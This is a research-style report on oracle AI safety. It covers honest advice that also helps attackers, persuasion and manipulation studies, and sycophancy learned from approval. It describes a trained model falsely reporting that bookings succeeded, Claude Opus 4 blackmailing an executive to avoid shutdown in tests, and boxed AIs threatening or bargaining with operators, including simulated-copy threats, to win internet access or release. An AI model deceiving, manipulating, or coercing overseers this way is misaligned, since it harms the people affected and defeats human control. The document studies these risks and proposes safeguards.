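Even an oracle that is always honest and accurate can give an answer that is useful to the wrong person. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* studies an oracle that advises two opponents, a defender it wants to help and an attacker it doesn't. Whatever one gains, the other loses. The oracle can't tell which of them is asking, and the attacker is at least as good at calculating as the defender. The paper proves that the following three conditions can't all hold:

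- The advice always lets the defender work out her best strategy.
- In at least one game, the advice doesn't let the attacker work out his.
- Both players receive the same advice.

Either strategy may be too hard for the players to find unaided. The proof relies on the fact that, in almost all games of this kind, anyone who knows the defender's best strategy can find the attacker's by solving a set of linear equations. If a hospital asked an oracle for the best way to guard its drug supply, and the situation fitted the model, a poisoner who saw the answer could calculate the best way to attack the supply.

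The theorem rules out perfect help for the defender, but an oracle might still give her partial help that is useless to the attacker. In one of the paper's examples, the world is in one of four equally likely states. Knowing the state guarantees a win for the defender in two of them and for the attacker in the other two. If the oracle always reveals the state, the defender wins half the time, no better than without advice. If it reveals only the states that favour her, she wins three quarters of the time.

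Silence can also reveal information. In another example, the oracle knows whether a defender is strong or weak, and can prove it publicly. When she is strong, the oracle announces it to deter attacks, so the attacker takes silence as a sign of weakness and launches a major attack. The defender's average payoff falls from 2 without the oracle to −3.5 with it, even though the oracle wants to help her and never says anything false.

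Developers could get around the theorem by screening users, so that the oracle can give different people different advice. The oracle could also ask questions that a genuine defender would find easier to answer, although an attacker might invent a convincing story. If it can't tell users apart, it can help one side more than the other only by choosing which truths to leave out. To do that, it has to predict how people will use its answer and decide whose interests count, and an instruction to answer truthfully doesn't specify how to do either.

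## Telling operators the truth without persuading or manipulating them

An answer is useful only if it changes what somebody believes or does. A doctor who learns that a drug damages the liver, for example, prescribes it less often. The specification therefore can't require that answers have no influence on the reader. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, make the same point about software that chooses the order of a pupil's maths exercises. The software would be useless if it didn't change what the pupil believes.

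Designers therefore have to separate acceptable influence from the rest. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, define the main terms as follows:

- **Persuasion** is any influence directed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour.
- **Rational persuasion** works through relevant facts and sound reasons, and succeeds only if they survive the person's own scrutiny.
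- **Manipulation** is persuasion that deliberately gets around or weakens a person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information.
- **Deception** is manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief.

Coercion restricts a person's choices instead of interfering with their judgement. It includes threats, which the next section covers.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) instead defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective that is hidden from the user. A countdown clock that rushes people into buying on a shopping site might count as manipulation for Akbulut and colleagues because it exploits a bias, but it might not count under this definition, because shoppers can see the clock and know that the shop wants to sell.

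### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues find that definitions of manipulation draw on four ideas, each hard to apply to a machine. Suppose developers train an oracle on doctors' ratings of its answers.

The oracle has an **incentive** to influence doctors if doing so raises its reward in training. Designers can look for this incentive by drawing a diagram of what affects what. The incentive exists if a path runs from the answer, through the doctor's state of mind, to the rating. But the oracle may never learn to act on it, and a model with no such incentive can still manipulate people by imitating manipulative text.

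Intent separates accidents from systematic behaviour. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if people can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. One possible test is whether the system changes its behaviour when its influence stops working. The chess-playing agent and the classifier in an earlier section differed in this way. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure intent, and several proposed tests require knowing what the system expects and values.

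**Covertness** is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Asking people what they noticed is an unreliable way to measure it, because they may misunderstand the system, and the question itself may prompt them to say they noticed something.

Harm is the reason most people care about manipulation, but not all manipulation is clearly harmful. For example, when a country registers everyone as an organ donor unless they opt out, registrations rise, partly because people don't bother to change the default. One definition counts an action as harmful if the person would have been better off without it. To apply that definition, somebody has to decide what "better off" means and what would have happened otherwise.

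### Four rules and four hard cases

An oracle's designers could turn these ideas into a rule in several ways. They could forbid false statements, covert influence, influence that the reader would reject on reflection, or choosing an answer for its effect on the reader. Four cases show where these rules differ:

- **Selected facts.** Ten trials have tested a drug, and three found a benefit. The oracle describes those three accurately and leaves out the other seven.
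- **A calming answer.** A frightened official asks how many people an epidemic will kill. The oracle gives the correct number, but first gives the much larger number who will recover, so that she stays calm.
- **A silent field.** The oracle answers "undetermined" to every question about gene therapy and answers fully elsewhere. As the previous section explained, such replies can be strictly true, but funders gradually move their money to other fields.
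- **A case for freedom.** An operator asks how to get better answers. The oracle replies that internet access would help, which is true, and gives sound reasons.

A ban on false statements permits all four. Carroll and colleagues give an everyday example of the first: someone who doesn't want a friend to board a plane can tell him about recent crashes that really happened. A definition reviewed in *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions* (2016) covers such cases. If *m* is the statement and *p* is the conclusion, the speaker deceives the listener when the speaker

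1. believes *m* and says it;
2. does not believe *p*;
3. expects the listener to infer *p* from *m*;
4. intends the listener to believe *p*.

Here *m* is "three trials found a benefit" and *p* is "the drug works". Requiring the oracle to leave the reader with no false beliefs, instead of judging its sentences, is the obvious fix, but it brings back Yudkowsky's problem with explanations, because an oracle that chooses its wording by predicting what she will conclude is an agent.

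A ban on covert influence addresses the problem of selected facts if the oracle must disclose how it selected them. The ban also lets the oracle calm the official by putting the recoveries first, as long as it tells her that it did so to reassure her. It is hard to decide how much the reader must know. She may not know how the oracle chose its words, how developers trained it, or even that a machine wrote the text, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that there is an answer for every context. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire. The ban also permits the argument for internet access, however dangerous the result, because that argument is completely open.

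The third rule handles the calming answer best, because an official could say in advance that she wants bad news delivered gently. Carroll and colleagues suggest something similar for social media, which is to ask users how they want to be influenced and ask again afterwards whether they approve of the change. But if the oracle has talked an operator into giving it internet access, she will probably approve, because the persuasion also changed what she approves of. Asking her only beforehand avoids this problem but also rules out arguments that would rightly have changed her mind. Nor can people judge an influence they never discover, so the funders would not know to object to the silence about gene therapy.

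The fourth rule concerns how the oracle arrives at an answer, so the same words can follow the rule or break it. "Undetermined" is acceptable if the oracle can't determine the answer, but not if it says so to influence where research money goes. The table applies each rule to each case.

| Case | No false statements | No covert influence | Nothing the reader would reject on reflection | Nothing chosen for its effect |
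|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected facts | Allowed | Forbidden unless disclosed | Forbidden if she finds out | Forbidden if meant to mislead |
| Calming answer | Allowed | Forbidden unless disclosed | Probably allowed | Forbidden |
| Silent field | Allowed | Forbidden, but hard to detect | Unclear, because nobody notices | Forbidden if meant to steer research |
| Case for freedom | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if she is convinced | Forbidden if meant to win freedom |

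Only the fourth rule can forbid all the dangerous versions of these cases. Developers can also act on it without judging which beliefs are good for the reader, because they decide what the training rewards. A later section describes designs that try to remove the reward for influencing the reader.

Operators can't check whether the oracle follows this rule by reading its answers. Taken literally, the rule also forbids the oracle from choosing an explanation because the doctor will understand it, since that is an effect on her too. A sensible compromise might be to let the oracle aim at being understood but not at any particular decision, though the two can be hard to separate. Suppose the doctor would understand two explanations equally well, but one would make her more likely to prescribe the drug. The rule forbids the oracle from choosing between them on that basis, but doesn't specify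 how it should choose instead.

### How well AI persuades people

How much this matters depends on how far text can change people's minds. There is now much better evidence on this than Yudkowsky's role-playing games as a boxed AI, described in the first section, which were informal and had a single human persuader and no control group.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a June preprint by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, describes four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. A typical persuasive conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes.

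| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement compared with control, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. In the first two experiments, no human persuader had a higher estimated effect than the AI average.

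In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to canvassers who had raised money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence per person compared with the control group, and talking to an AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage came mainly from how much it wrote. It averaged 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of about 37. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims explained 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of *accurate* claims explained 75 per cent. Participants' sense that the persuader had lied was almost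 uncorrelated with the share of its claims that were false.

These effects mostly faded. In a follow-up with participants from the first three experiments 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. But an operator who is persuaded to connect an oracle to the internet could do so the same day, and changing their mind months later may not undo the consequences.

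The AI in these experiments had instructions to persuade, which an oracle would not have. The results therefore show what such systems can do, but not how they behave when someone just asks a question. Still, they undermine the idea that an oracle is neutral if it only supplies facts. Supplying many facts quickly was the most effective technique the researchers had, and it worked largely regardless of whether the facts were true.

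The largest study of 2025, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues), had similar results. It tested 19 language models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 27 per cent more persuasive than just telling it to be persuasive, but also made some of the most persuasive models less accurate. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62 per cent of the time with this instruction, and 78 per cent of the time with other instructions. Giving models personal information about the reader increased persuasiveness much less, by under half a point on average.

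Part of this study comes close to directly testing what happens when answers are chosen for their effect. The researchers trained a second model to predict how much each reply would change the reader's mind. At each turn of the conversation, the first model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the second picked the one it expected to be most persuasive. With openly available models, this raised persuasiveness by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points, though nobody had told the system to say anything false. In a separate test, telling a model to invent information made it no more persuasive, which suggests that the inaccuracy was a by-product of selecting for persuasion and not the reason the selected replies persuaded people. The drop in accuracy is small, but it came from choosing among as few as 12 replies written by a model that hadn't been trained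 to persuade.

Akbulut and colleagues tested manipulation in nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. They gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal in conversations about public policy, finance or health. In one condition they also told it to use particular manipulative techniques, and in another they told it not to deceive anyone. The model could change people's beliefs and behaviour, but how often it used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict its success. An oracle's operators therefore can't measure the danger just by counting the manipulative techniques in its answers.

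### Flattery and manipulation learned from approval

An oracle could also learn to manipulate people without anyone giving it a hidden goal. Developers often train models on people's judgements of their answers, and people like answers that agree with them. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis of training data from the AI company Anthropic, in which matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines the resulting fault, sycophancy, as a tendency to endorse a user's false belief when the prompt reveals that belief.

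Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that this kind of training can produce behavior much worse than flattery. They trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on approval from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and got an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users talked about problems such as drug abuse and approved when the model encouraged the behavior, so it learned to encourage it.

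The researchers then made only 2 per cent of the simulated users in the second setting respond this way. The model learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and encouraged their harmful behaviour, but still gave everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model. An operator who checked 100 random conversations would see about two bad ones on average.

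Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. When another model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about its success but learned to talk users out of travelling, for example by mentioning the weather at their destination. A ban on false statements would have caught the lying but not the attempts to discourage travel.

Williams and colleagues' model could identify vulnerable users. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a model can't. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the reactions of simulated users, some of whom secretly wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, and varied the share of these users from zero to half. They then gave the model 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they are to blame. The forum's readers had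 judged half of the posters to be at fault.

The model initially told posters who were at fault that they were not in the wrong 34 per cent of the time. This rate stayed close to 34 per cent when no training users wanted validation, and rose by 3 to 4 percentage points for every 10 points added to the share who did. Asking for honesty did not measurably protect posters. The rate rose by 11 points for posters at fault who asked the model to tell them directly if they were wrong, and by 13 points for those who did not ask.

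The model recognised who was to blame as well as before and still treated posters who were at fault differently from those who were not, but it had lowered the standard for reassuring anyone. The training changed its answers more than its ability to judge fault, which is the gap between knowledge and honesty described in the previous section. When the researchers stated the users' wishes openly during training, the model mostly went back to targeting and reassured validation-seekers almost every time, whether or not they were at fault.

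Hiding the reader's identity from an oracle therefore isn't enough. If the oracle can tell who wants reassurance, it may learn to flatter those people, and if it can't, it may learn to flatter everyone. Both experiments used small models and simulated users, so the size of the effects may differ for larger systems or real people. But any oracle whose training rewards approval has the same incentive, because its training scores each answer by its effect on a reader.

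### Choosing questions that limit the damage

Operators can't see why an oracle chose its words, but they can decide what to ask and how much text to accept in reply. The safest questions have answers that somebody can check before acting on them. A doctor could ask which of 200 existing compounds blocks a particular protein, instead of asking how to cure a disease. A laboratory could then test the three that the oracle names, and she would lose a week if the oracle had lied. More generally, according to *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020), a hostile oracle can only waste a little of a person's time when she can easily work out how good its suggestion is.

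A narrow question also gives the oracle less room to steer its operators. It answers the question about compounds with three names from a list, so it can't surround them with 37 persuasive claims. It could still pick compounds that work but have a hidden flaw that the laboratory's test doesn't cover, so the consequences of using the answer should also be reversible. The laboratory can try a compound on cells in a dish and then abandon it, whereas adding the compound to a city's water supply might do permanent harm before anyone noticed the flaw.

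Long, open conversations are a bad idea, partly because they make an AI more persuasive. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with an AI was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a single 200-word message from the same model, so limiting the AI to one such message would remove roughly a third of its persuasive effect. A 2026 experiment by their colleagues also supports limits on length and speed, although the limited AI was still as persuasive as a coached debating champion. Follow-up questions can also make the answers worse. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* cites an experiment in which asking "Are you sure?" reduced the performance of all ten models tested.

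Some of the hard cases need other precautions. To detect whether the oracle is withholding answers in one field, operators could ask questions with known answers in many fields and compare how often it returns "undetermined". If it answers 80 per cent of them in other areas of medicine but 5 per cent in gene therapy, they should be suspicious, though the field might simply be harder. To avoid being talked into giving the oracle internet access, operators could decide in advance that no one who has read its answers may vote on its freedom. They would sometimes reject a good argument, but that is usually much less harmful than accepting a bad one.

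These rules exclude many of the questions people want an oracle to answer. A doctor whose patient has four interacting illnesses can't reduce the problem to a list, test the answer in a dish or undo the treatment, and she will probably need to ask follow-up questions. The rules are most helpful in chemistry, engineering and mathematics, where checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, and least helpful in economics and politics.

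### Testing advice from an oracle that may be hostile

Miller and colleagues proposed using chess to test whether people can benefit from an oracle they don't trust. A player would receive advice from one of two oracles, both much stronger at chess than she is, one trying to help her win and the other to make her lose. She knows the probability of getting each but not which one she has, and the hostile oracle is likely enough that blindly following the advice would be worse than ignoring it.

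The researchers suggested creating the oracles with the method behind AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Four AIs would train together or separately: the two oracles, a player that receives the advice, and an opponent that has no information about the oracles. The player would choose a move before receiving the advice, then either keep that move or switch to one an oracle suggested, so the researchers could see whether the advice had changed the choice. Humans could replace the AI player once the oracles were good enough.

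The main result would be how likely the oracle must be to be friendly before the player begins to listen. A threshold of 40 per cent would be worse news for the use of powerful oracles than one of 20 per cent. Researchers could also vary the length of the messages, the gap in skill and whether the player may ask questions. If she did best by following only the advice she understood, that would suggest comprehensible answers are the key to using an untrusted oracle.

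Miller and colleagues use simpler games to show what affects the threshold. Suppose that a prize is behind one of *N* doors, and the player may open one. Guessing wins with probability 1/*N*. A friendly oracle always points to the prize and a hostile one never does, so following the advice wins with probability *p*, the chance that the oracle is friendly. She should listen whenever

*p* > 1/*N*

Someone choosing among 100 doors should follow an oracle even if it is 98 per cent likely to be hostile, because she would almost certainly lose without its advice. For the same reason, people with a desperate problem may be right to take advice from an oracle they have good grounds to distrust.

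Now suppose that she must open two doors, one after the other, and gets advice before each. One door hides a large prize and another a small one. If the first piece of advice leads her to the large prize, she can trust the second, because a hostile oracle would never gain by giving it to her. But the researchers then add a trap that goes off only if she opens its door second, and that harms her far more than the large prize helps her. A hostile oracle now gains by leading her to the large prize first, because she will then trust the advice that leads her into the trap.

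Some invented numbers show how much this changes. Let the large prize be worth 10, the small one 3 and the trap −100, with 100 doors and a 90 per cent chance that the oracle is friendly. Both kinds of oracle lead her to the large prize, so she has learned nothing about which one she has. Following the second piece of advice is worth

0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × (−100) = −7.3

on average, while picking one of the other 99 doors at random is worth about −1. She should ignore an oracle that is probably friendly and has just been right. A good record protects operators only if a hostile oracle could never gain more from one later betrayal than it lost by building the record, which is another reason to ask questions whose consequences are reversible.

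Chess also shows why it is hard to forbid an oracle from choosing answers for their effect. The best move often looks strange to a human, and a player who distrusts her oracle will reject it. A friendly oracle therefore has to suggest good moves that also look good to her, while a hostile one looks for moves that seem good but turn out badly a few turns later. Both have to predict how she will react, and the hostile oracle can write anything the friendly one writes to win her trust.

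Miller and colleagues also suggested letting the two oracles argue in front of the player, and trying tasks such as designing a bridge in a simulator. They warned that a hostile oracle's designs could be dangerous outside the game, since real engineers might miss a hidden flaw in a bridge. The training would also be useless against an oracle that could talk its operators into acting against their own interests, which a chess program can't do. A developer who had learned to outwit chess oracles might wrongly conclude that he could handle a general one.

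<!-- Note to the editor, not part of the report: Ward and others' formal definition of deception is left out, as is the Sahbane paper that restates it. The research tool barred the Ward paper, and the researcher's note leaves open whether the bar covers its content. The section uses the definition reviewed in the 2016 formal-logic paper instead. The researcher did not search for experiments that followed the chess proposal. -->

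## Threats and offers made through answers

An oracle that fails to persuade or manipulate its operators might still pressure them. Unlike manipulation, which gets around a person's judgement, a threat can work on someone who is thinking clearly. If an oracle tells a doctor that it will corrupt the next answer it gives her unless she connects it to the internet, and she believes it, giving in may be the sensible choice.

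Threats are easy to confuse with other statements that link something she might do to something that might happen:

- **Warning:** "If you double the dose, his liver will fail." The oracle predicts a harm that it would not cause.
- **Threat:** "If you keep me offline, I will give you wrong doses." The oracle would cause the harm itself, and it says so to change her choice.
- **Offer:** "If you connect me, I will design a better drug." The oracle would provide the benefit itself, and again says so to change her choice.
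- **Argument:** "Internet access would let me read this month's trials." This gives her a reason that doesn't depend on what the oracle decides to do to her.

Whether an oracle is making a threat or an offer depends on what the questioner could otherwise expect. "Connect me and I will answer" is an offer if the oracle owed her nothing, and a threat if she was going to get an answer anyway. People often disagree about which of these applies to them. An oracle's designers can settle this by specifying that it answers every permitted question without conditions. Any promise to answer in return for a favour is then a threat to withhold the answer.

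### What makes a threat credible

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict* why threats are hard to make believable. Someone who makes a threat usually says that they will do something they would prefer not to do when the time comes. A threat is therefore credible only under three conditions:

1. The speaker is able to cause the harm.
2. The speaker will have a reason to cause it after a refusal, or has made a commitment that it can't easily break.
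3. The listener receives the threat and understands it.

An army that burns the bridge behind it meets the second condition because it can no longer retreat, which makes its threat to fight believable. Under the third condition, people who can't be reached are protected because a threat they never receive can't change their decisions.

Suppose that an oracle threatens the doctor with a loss of 100 unless she accepts a loss of 5 by doing what it asks. If she thinks there is a 0.1 probability that it will follow through, her expected loss from refusing is 10, so she does better to give in. Giving in is better whenever she puts the probability above 0.05, which means a threat can work even if she thinks it is probably a bluff.

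The oracle's position is more difficult. Suppose it gains 5 if she complies and loses 2, for example in computing time, if it carries out the threat.

| What happens | Oracle | Doctor |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| She gives in | 5 | −5 |
| She refuses and it carries out the threat | −2 | −100 |
| She refuses and it backs down | 0 | 0 |

Once she has refused, the oracle does better to back down, because it would lose 2 by causing the harm and gain nothing. If she knows this, she will refuse. But if the oracle has bound itself to carry out the threat, she will give in, because she would lose 5 by complying and 100 by refusing.

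She can make a commitment too. If the oracle must follow through and expects her to give in with probability *q*, the threat is worth making only if

5*q* − 2(1 − *q*) > 0

which means that *q* must be above 2/7. If it expects her to refuse more than about 71 per cent of the time, it does better to say nothing. An oracle that is free to back down could still bluff at no cost in this table, but in practice a bluff might lead its operators to switch it off.

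People disagree about what a blackmail victim should do if she has made no commitment and the threat has already arrived. The essay *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* imagines a near-perfect predictor who threatens to publish an embarrassing secret unless the victim pays 100 dollars. He loses a little by making the threat, and would not have made it unless he had predicted that she would pay. According to the essay, everyone agrees that a victim who can commit beforehand should commit to not paying. Under causal decision theory, which compares the effects of actions from now on, a victim who has made no commitment should pay if the secret is worth more than 100 dollars to her. Functional decision theory treats her choice as the output of a rule that the predictor has already taken into account. Under this theory she should refuse, because people who follow a rule of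 refusing don't receive the threat. The essay suggests regarding functional decision theory as a theory of which commitments to make. Operators don't have to settle the dispute, since they can commit before they ask the first question.

A harder objection is that the oracle might also commit in advance to punishing every refusal, whatever policy its operators have adopted. Each side then gains by committing before the other, and if both commit, the oracle carries out its threat and both lose. The operators have an advantage because they exist before the oracle does and can choose its aims. The oracle could also misjudge the operators and threaten them anyway, since a policy of refusal deters only a system that knows about the policy and believes it.

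Reputation can also give a speaker a reason to follow through. An oracle gains nothing from a hospital by punishing it, but the punishment might frighten a hundred other hospitals that use the same system. The simple example leaves this out because it has only one listener.

### What a system that only answers could threaten

An oracle can withhold or corrupt its answers. It loses almost nothing by withholding them, so the second condition is easy to meet, and the threat becomes more serious as people come to depend on the oracle. Corrupted answers are worse than none for a doctor who can't tell a wrong dose from a right one. But the oracle can carry out either punishment only after she refuses its demand. If the operators wipe the oracle after every answer, the copy that made the threat no longer exists when she asks her next question, and the new copy won't know that she refused unless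 somebody tells it.

An oracle could avoid this difficulty by causing the harm first. Suppose a drug it designed last month is slowly poisoning patients, and it now offers to name the antidote in return for internet access. It can carry out this threat by staying silent, since the patients will die without the antidote. Resetting gives less protection here, because a fresh copy could recognise the poison from the drug's formula. Testing drugs before use and choosing questions whose consequences people can reverse would help more.

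The oracle might instead threaten to punish the doctor if anyone ever releases or copies it. Suppose she puts the probability of release at 0.2, and the probability that a released oracle would bother to punish her also at 0.2. The combined probability is 0.04, just below the 0.05 at which she should give in. The oracle can overcome this by threatening a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, since a larger threat is no harder to make. A listener who multiplies every claimed harm by a small probability will give in to anyone who names a large enough number, which is a good reason to decide in advance to refuse instead of calculating each time. Complying would also guarantee that the oracle is released and able to cause harm.

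### People simulated inside the box

In 2010, Armstrong described a threat that needs no access to the outside world. In *The AI in a box boxes you*, a boxed AI tells its operator, Dave, that it will create several million conscious copies of him and torture each for a thousand subjective years unless he releases it. It adds that it will put the copies in exactly the situation he was in five minutes ago, and torture them only if they decide not to let it out. Then it asks how sure he is that he is outside the box.

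The copies are hostages if Dave cares about them. But the last question is meant to work even if he doesn't. If there are *N* copies with the same experiences as his, and he thinks he is equally likely to be any of them, the probability that he is the original is only

1/(*N* + 1)

The essay *The Hour I First Believed* (2018), a half-serious April Fools' Day post, calls this "simulation capture" and concludes that the original and all the copies would probably want to do what the AI says. *Defeating Dr. Evil with Self-Locating Belief* (2004), by the philosopher Adam Elga, discusses a similar case. Dr. Evil learns that someone has made a duplicate of him and will torture it unless it surrenders. Elga argued that Dr. Evil should think he is as likely to be the duplicate as the original, and so should surrender.

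Dave has several good replies. One is that the AI may be unable to do what it claims. Simulating a million copies of him for a thousand years each would produce a billion years of experience. To fit that into the minute before Dave reaches the switch, the AI would need the equivalent of more than 500 trillion human brains running at normal speed. It would also need a detailed record of his brain, and it has only exchanged text with him. The AI could answer that a copy's beliefs about the hardware would be false, but Dave would then have reason to doubt everything he knows, including the claim that there are copies.

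On the simplest calculation, a very large *N* doesn't make a doubtful claim more convincing. If Dave gives the AI's story a 1 per cent chance of being true, the chance that he is a copy is also about 1 per cent, whether the AI claims a thousand copies or a billion. But some theories of self-locating belief count a hypothesis as more likely if it contains more observers in his position. On those theories, a larger *N* makes the AI's story much more likely, so this argument depends on an unsettled question in philosophy.

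The AI also has no obvious reason to carry out its threat. Torturing the copies after Dave refuses uses computing power, and Dave can't check whether it happened. Armstrong later asked readers to consider the case in which Dave knows from the AI's design that it is trustworthy. A trustworthy AI would do what it threatened. Developers want an oracle to be honest, but if an honest oracle wants something, its threats are more effective than a known liar's because people can believe them.

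Many readers of Armstrong's post thought Dave should resolve always to press the reset button. An AI that can simulate him accurately enough to make the threat work can also predict that he will press it, so it has no reason to make the threat. If it can't predict him, it probably can't copy him either. This is the refusal policy from the worked example, and it has the same weakness if the AI makes a mistake or has already committed itself. The AI might also say that it predicted his choice earlier and has already tortured the copies or spared them, so pressing the button can't help them. His reply then depends on which of the two decision theories he accepts.

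Even if Dave believes the whole story, he has reason to refuse. He and the copies will all make the same decision, so he can compare the two outcomes as though he were choosing for everyone. If they refuse, a million copies suffer for a total of a billion years, which is how much experience the world's eight billion people live through in about six and a half weeks. An AI willing to torture people for advantage could, once free, do comparable harm to humanity for much longer than that. This comparison won't persuade someone who cares only about his own fate, which is a reason not to give one person sole control of the release.

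Another suggestion is to promise that a friendly AI will later run far more copies of Dave and reward those that refuse. Dave would then be more likely to be a copy that gains by refusing. But nobody today can ensure that the people or machines responsible for keeping this promise will do so, and the boxed AI could respond by claiming to run more copies of its own.

### An AI that bargains with the oracle

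The 2012 analysis by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom includes a stranger case, in which the oracle simulates another AI that bargains with it over the answer. Suppose an official asks what the economy will look like in 20 years. If another superintelligence is likely to exist by then, the oracle may have to model it in detail to forecast well. The simulated AI could work out that it is part of a forecast and that its behaviour will affect the answer.

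A simulated AI may have something to trade with the oracle, even though the oracle can delete it at any time. It could offer a deal in which the oracle's forecast includes advice that leads people to build the AI, and the real version then makes the forecast come true. An oracle that wants a high score for accuracy 20 years later would have a reason to accept.

The official would see a forecast but never learn of the deal, so only the oracle could refuse it. An oracle that doesn't care how its forecast scores in the future has nothing to gain from the offer. Copies of an oracle could make similar deals with one another, a problem that the designs in the next section must also address.

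### Blackmail in Anthropic's experiments

There is some experimental evidence that language models will make threats. Palat's *Did internet's 'evil AI' stories shape Claude’s blackmail behaviour?* describes a 2025 test in which Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4 access to a fictional company's email. The messages indicated that the company would shut the model down and that the executive responsible for the shutdown was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* puts the rate for Opus 4 at up to 96 per cent.

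Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) recall in *Teaching Claude Why* that models from across the industry sometimes behaved this way in these fictional dilemmas. The Jerusalem Post adds that the behaviour appeared when the models had no clear ethical way out. The rates therefore show what models did when researchers had left them few other options, and don't indicate how often they would blackmail someone in ordinary use.

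These models were also acting as agents, with an email account they could use to send the threat and to carry it out by writing to other people. An oracle that answers one doctor in a sealed room couldn't write to anyone else. But an oracle that serves a whole hospital could reveal her secret in its answer to another user. To prevent that, operators would have to keep private information from one person's questions out of the answers others receive.

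Anthropic now thinks that the behaviour came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, and that later training neither worsened nor improved it. If so, the threats may be partly imitation, just as a predictor continuing a story about a swindler might write a swindle. A predictor imitating a threat wouldn't be planning to carry it out, but its operator might not know that.

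Anthropic has since trained Claude against this behaviour, and reports that every model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail completely in this test. According to Palat, the company found that showing the model examples of good behaviour wasn't enough, and that teaching it why the bad behaviour was wrong worked better.

A replication from June 2026 gave a similar result for other models. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) tested a way of prompting models to reason about ethics, using the blackmail scenario and another in which a model could leak confidential files to a competitor. The models clearly refused to leak the files. In the blackmail scenario, they either refused or ran out of space partway through what looked like a refusal. The prompting method therefore had no harmful behaviour to reduce, and the paper says a real test will need harder and less public scenarios. A model may do well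 on a famous test because its developers trained it on similar cases or because it recognises the plot.

Other kinds of misbehaviour have persisted. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports four further failures by models acting as autonomous agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. NDTV's *Why Did Claude AI Try To Blackmail An Executive?* reports Anthropic's warning that its auditing methods can't yet rule out such behaviour as models become more capable. The later results are good evidence that developers can train away a threat they know about, but much weaker evidence about threats nobody has thought to test.

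### Removing the reason to threaten

The specification should give the oracle no stake in how its operators respond. In the worked example, the doctor's compliance would be worth 0 to the oracle instead of 5, so it would gain nothing from a threat, even one with no downside. Designers also have to remove indirect stakes. Yudkowsky, for example, expected an oracle to develop an interest in getting more data.

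The oracle should also carry no commitments from one question to the next, so operators have to reset it and keep old threats out of the text it reads. Designers could go further and forbid it from making its own conduct conditional on what people do. Taken literally, that rule would also ban useful answers such as "If you send me the blood test, I can narrow down the diagnosis." The test result makes a better answer possible, whereas an oracle making a threat could already give the better answer but withholds it. A reader can't always tell from the text which is happening.

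Finally, the operators need to set a refusal policy before they ask anything. Under this policy, they might discard any answer containing a threat or a conditional offer, stop the oracle, and let people who haven't read the answer decide whether to restart it. A separate program could screen answers first to keep threats from reaching anyone they could frighten. The program would sometimes delete a genuine warning by mistake, which could harm patients if the oracle were used in a hospital.

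The policy deters an oracle only if the oracle expects people to follow it. A hospital that promises to refuse but gives in whenever a patient is dying may leave *q* well above 2/7. Deterrence does not work on a model that writes threats by imitation, but discarding the answer still limits the damage.

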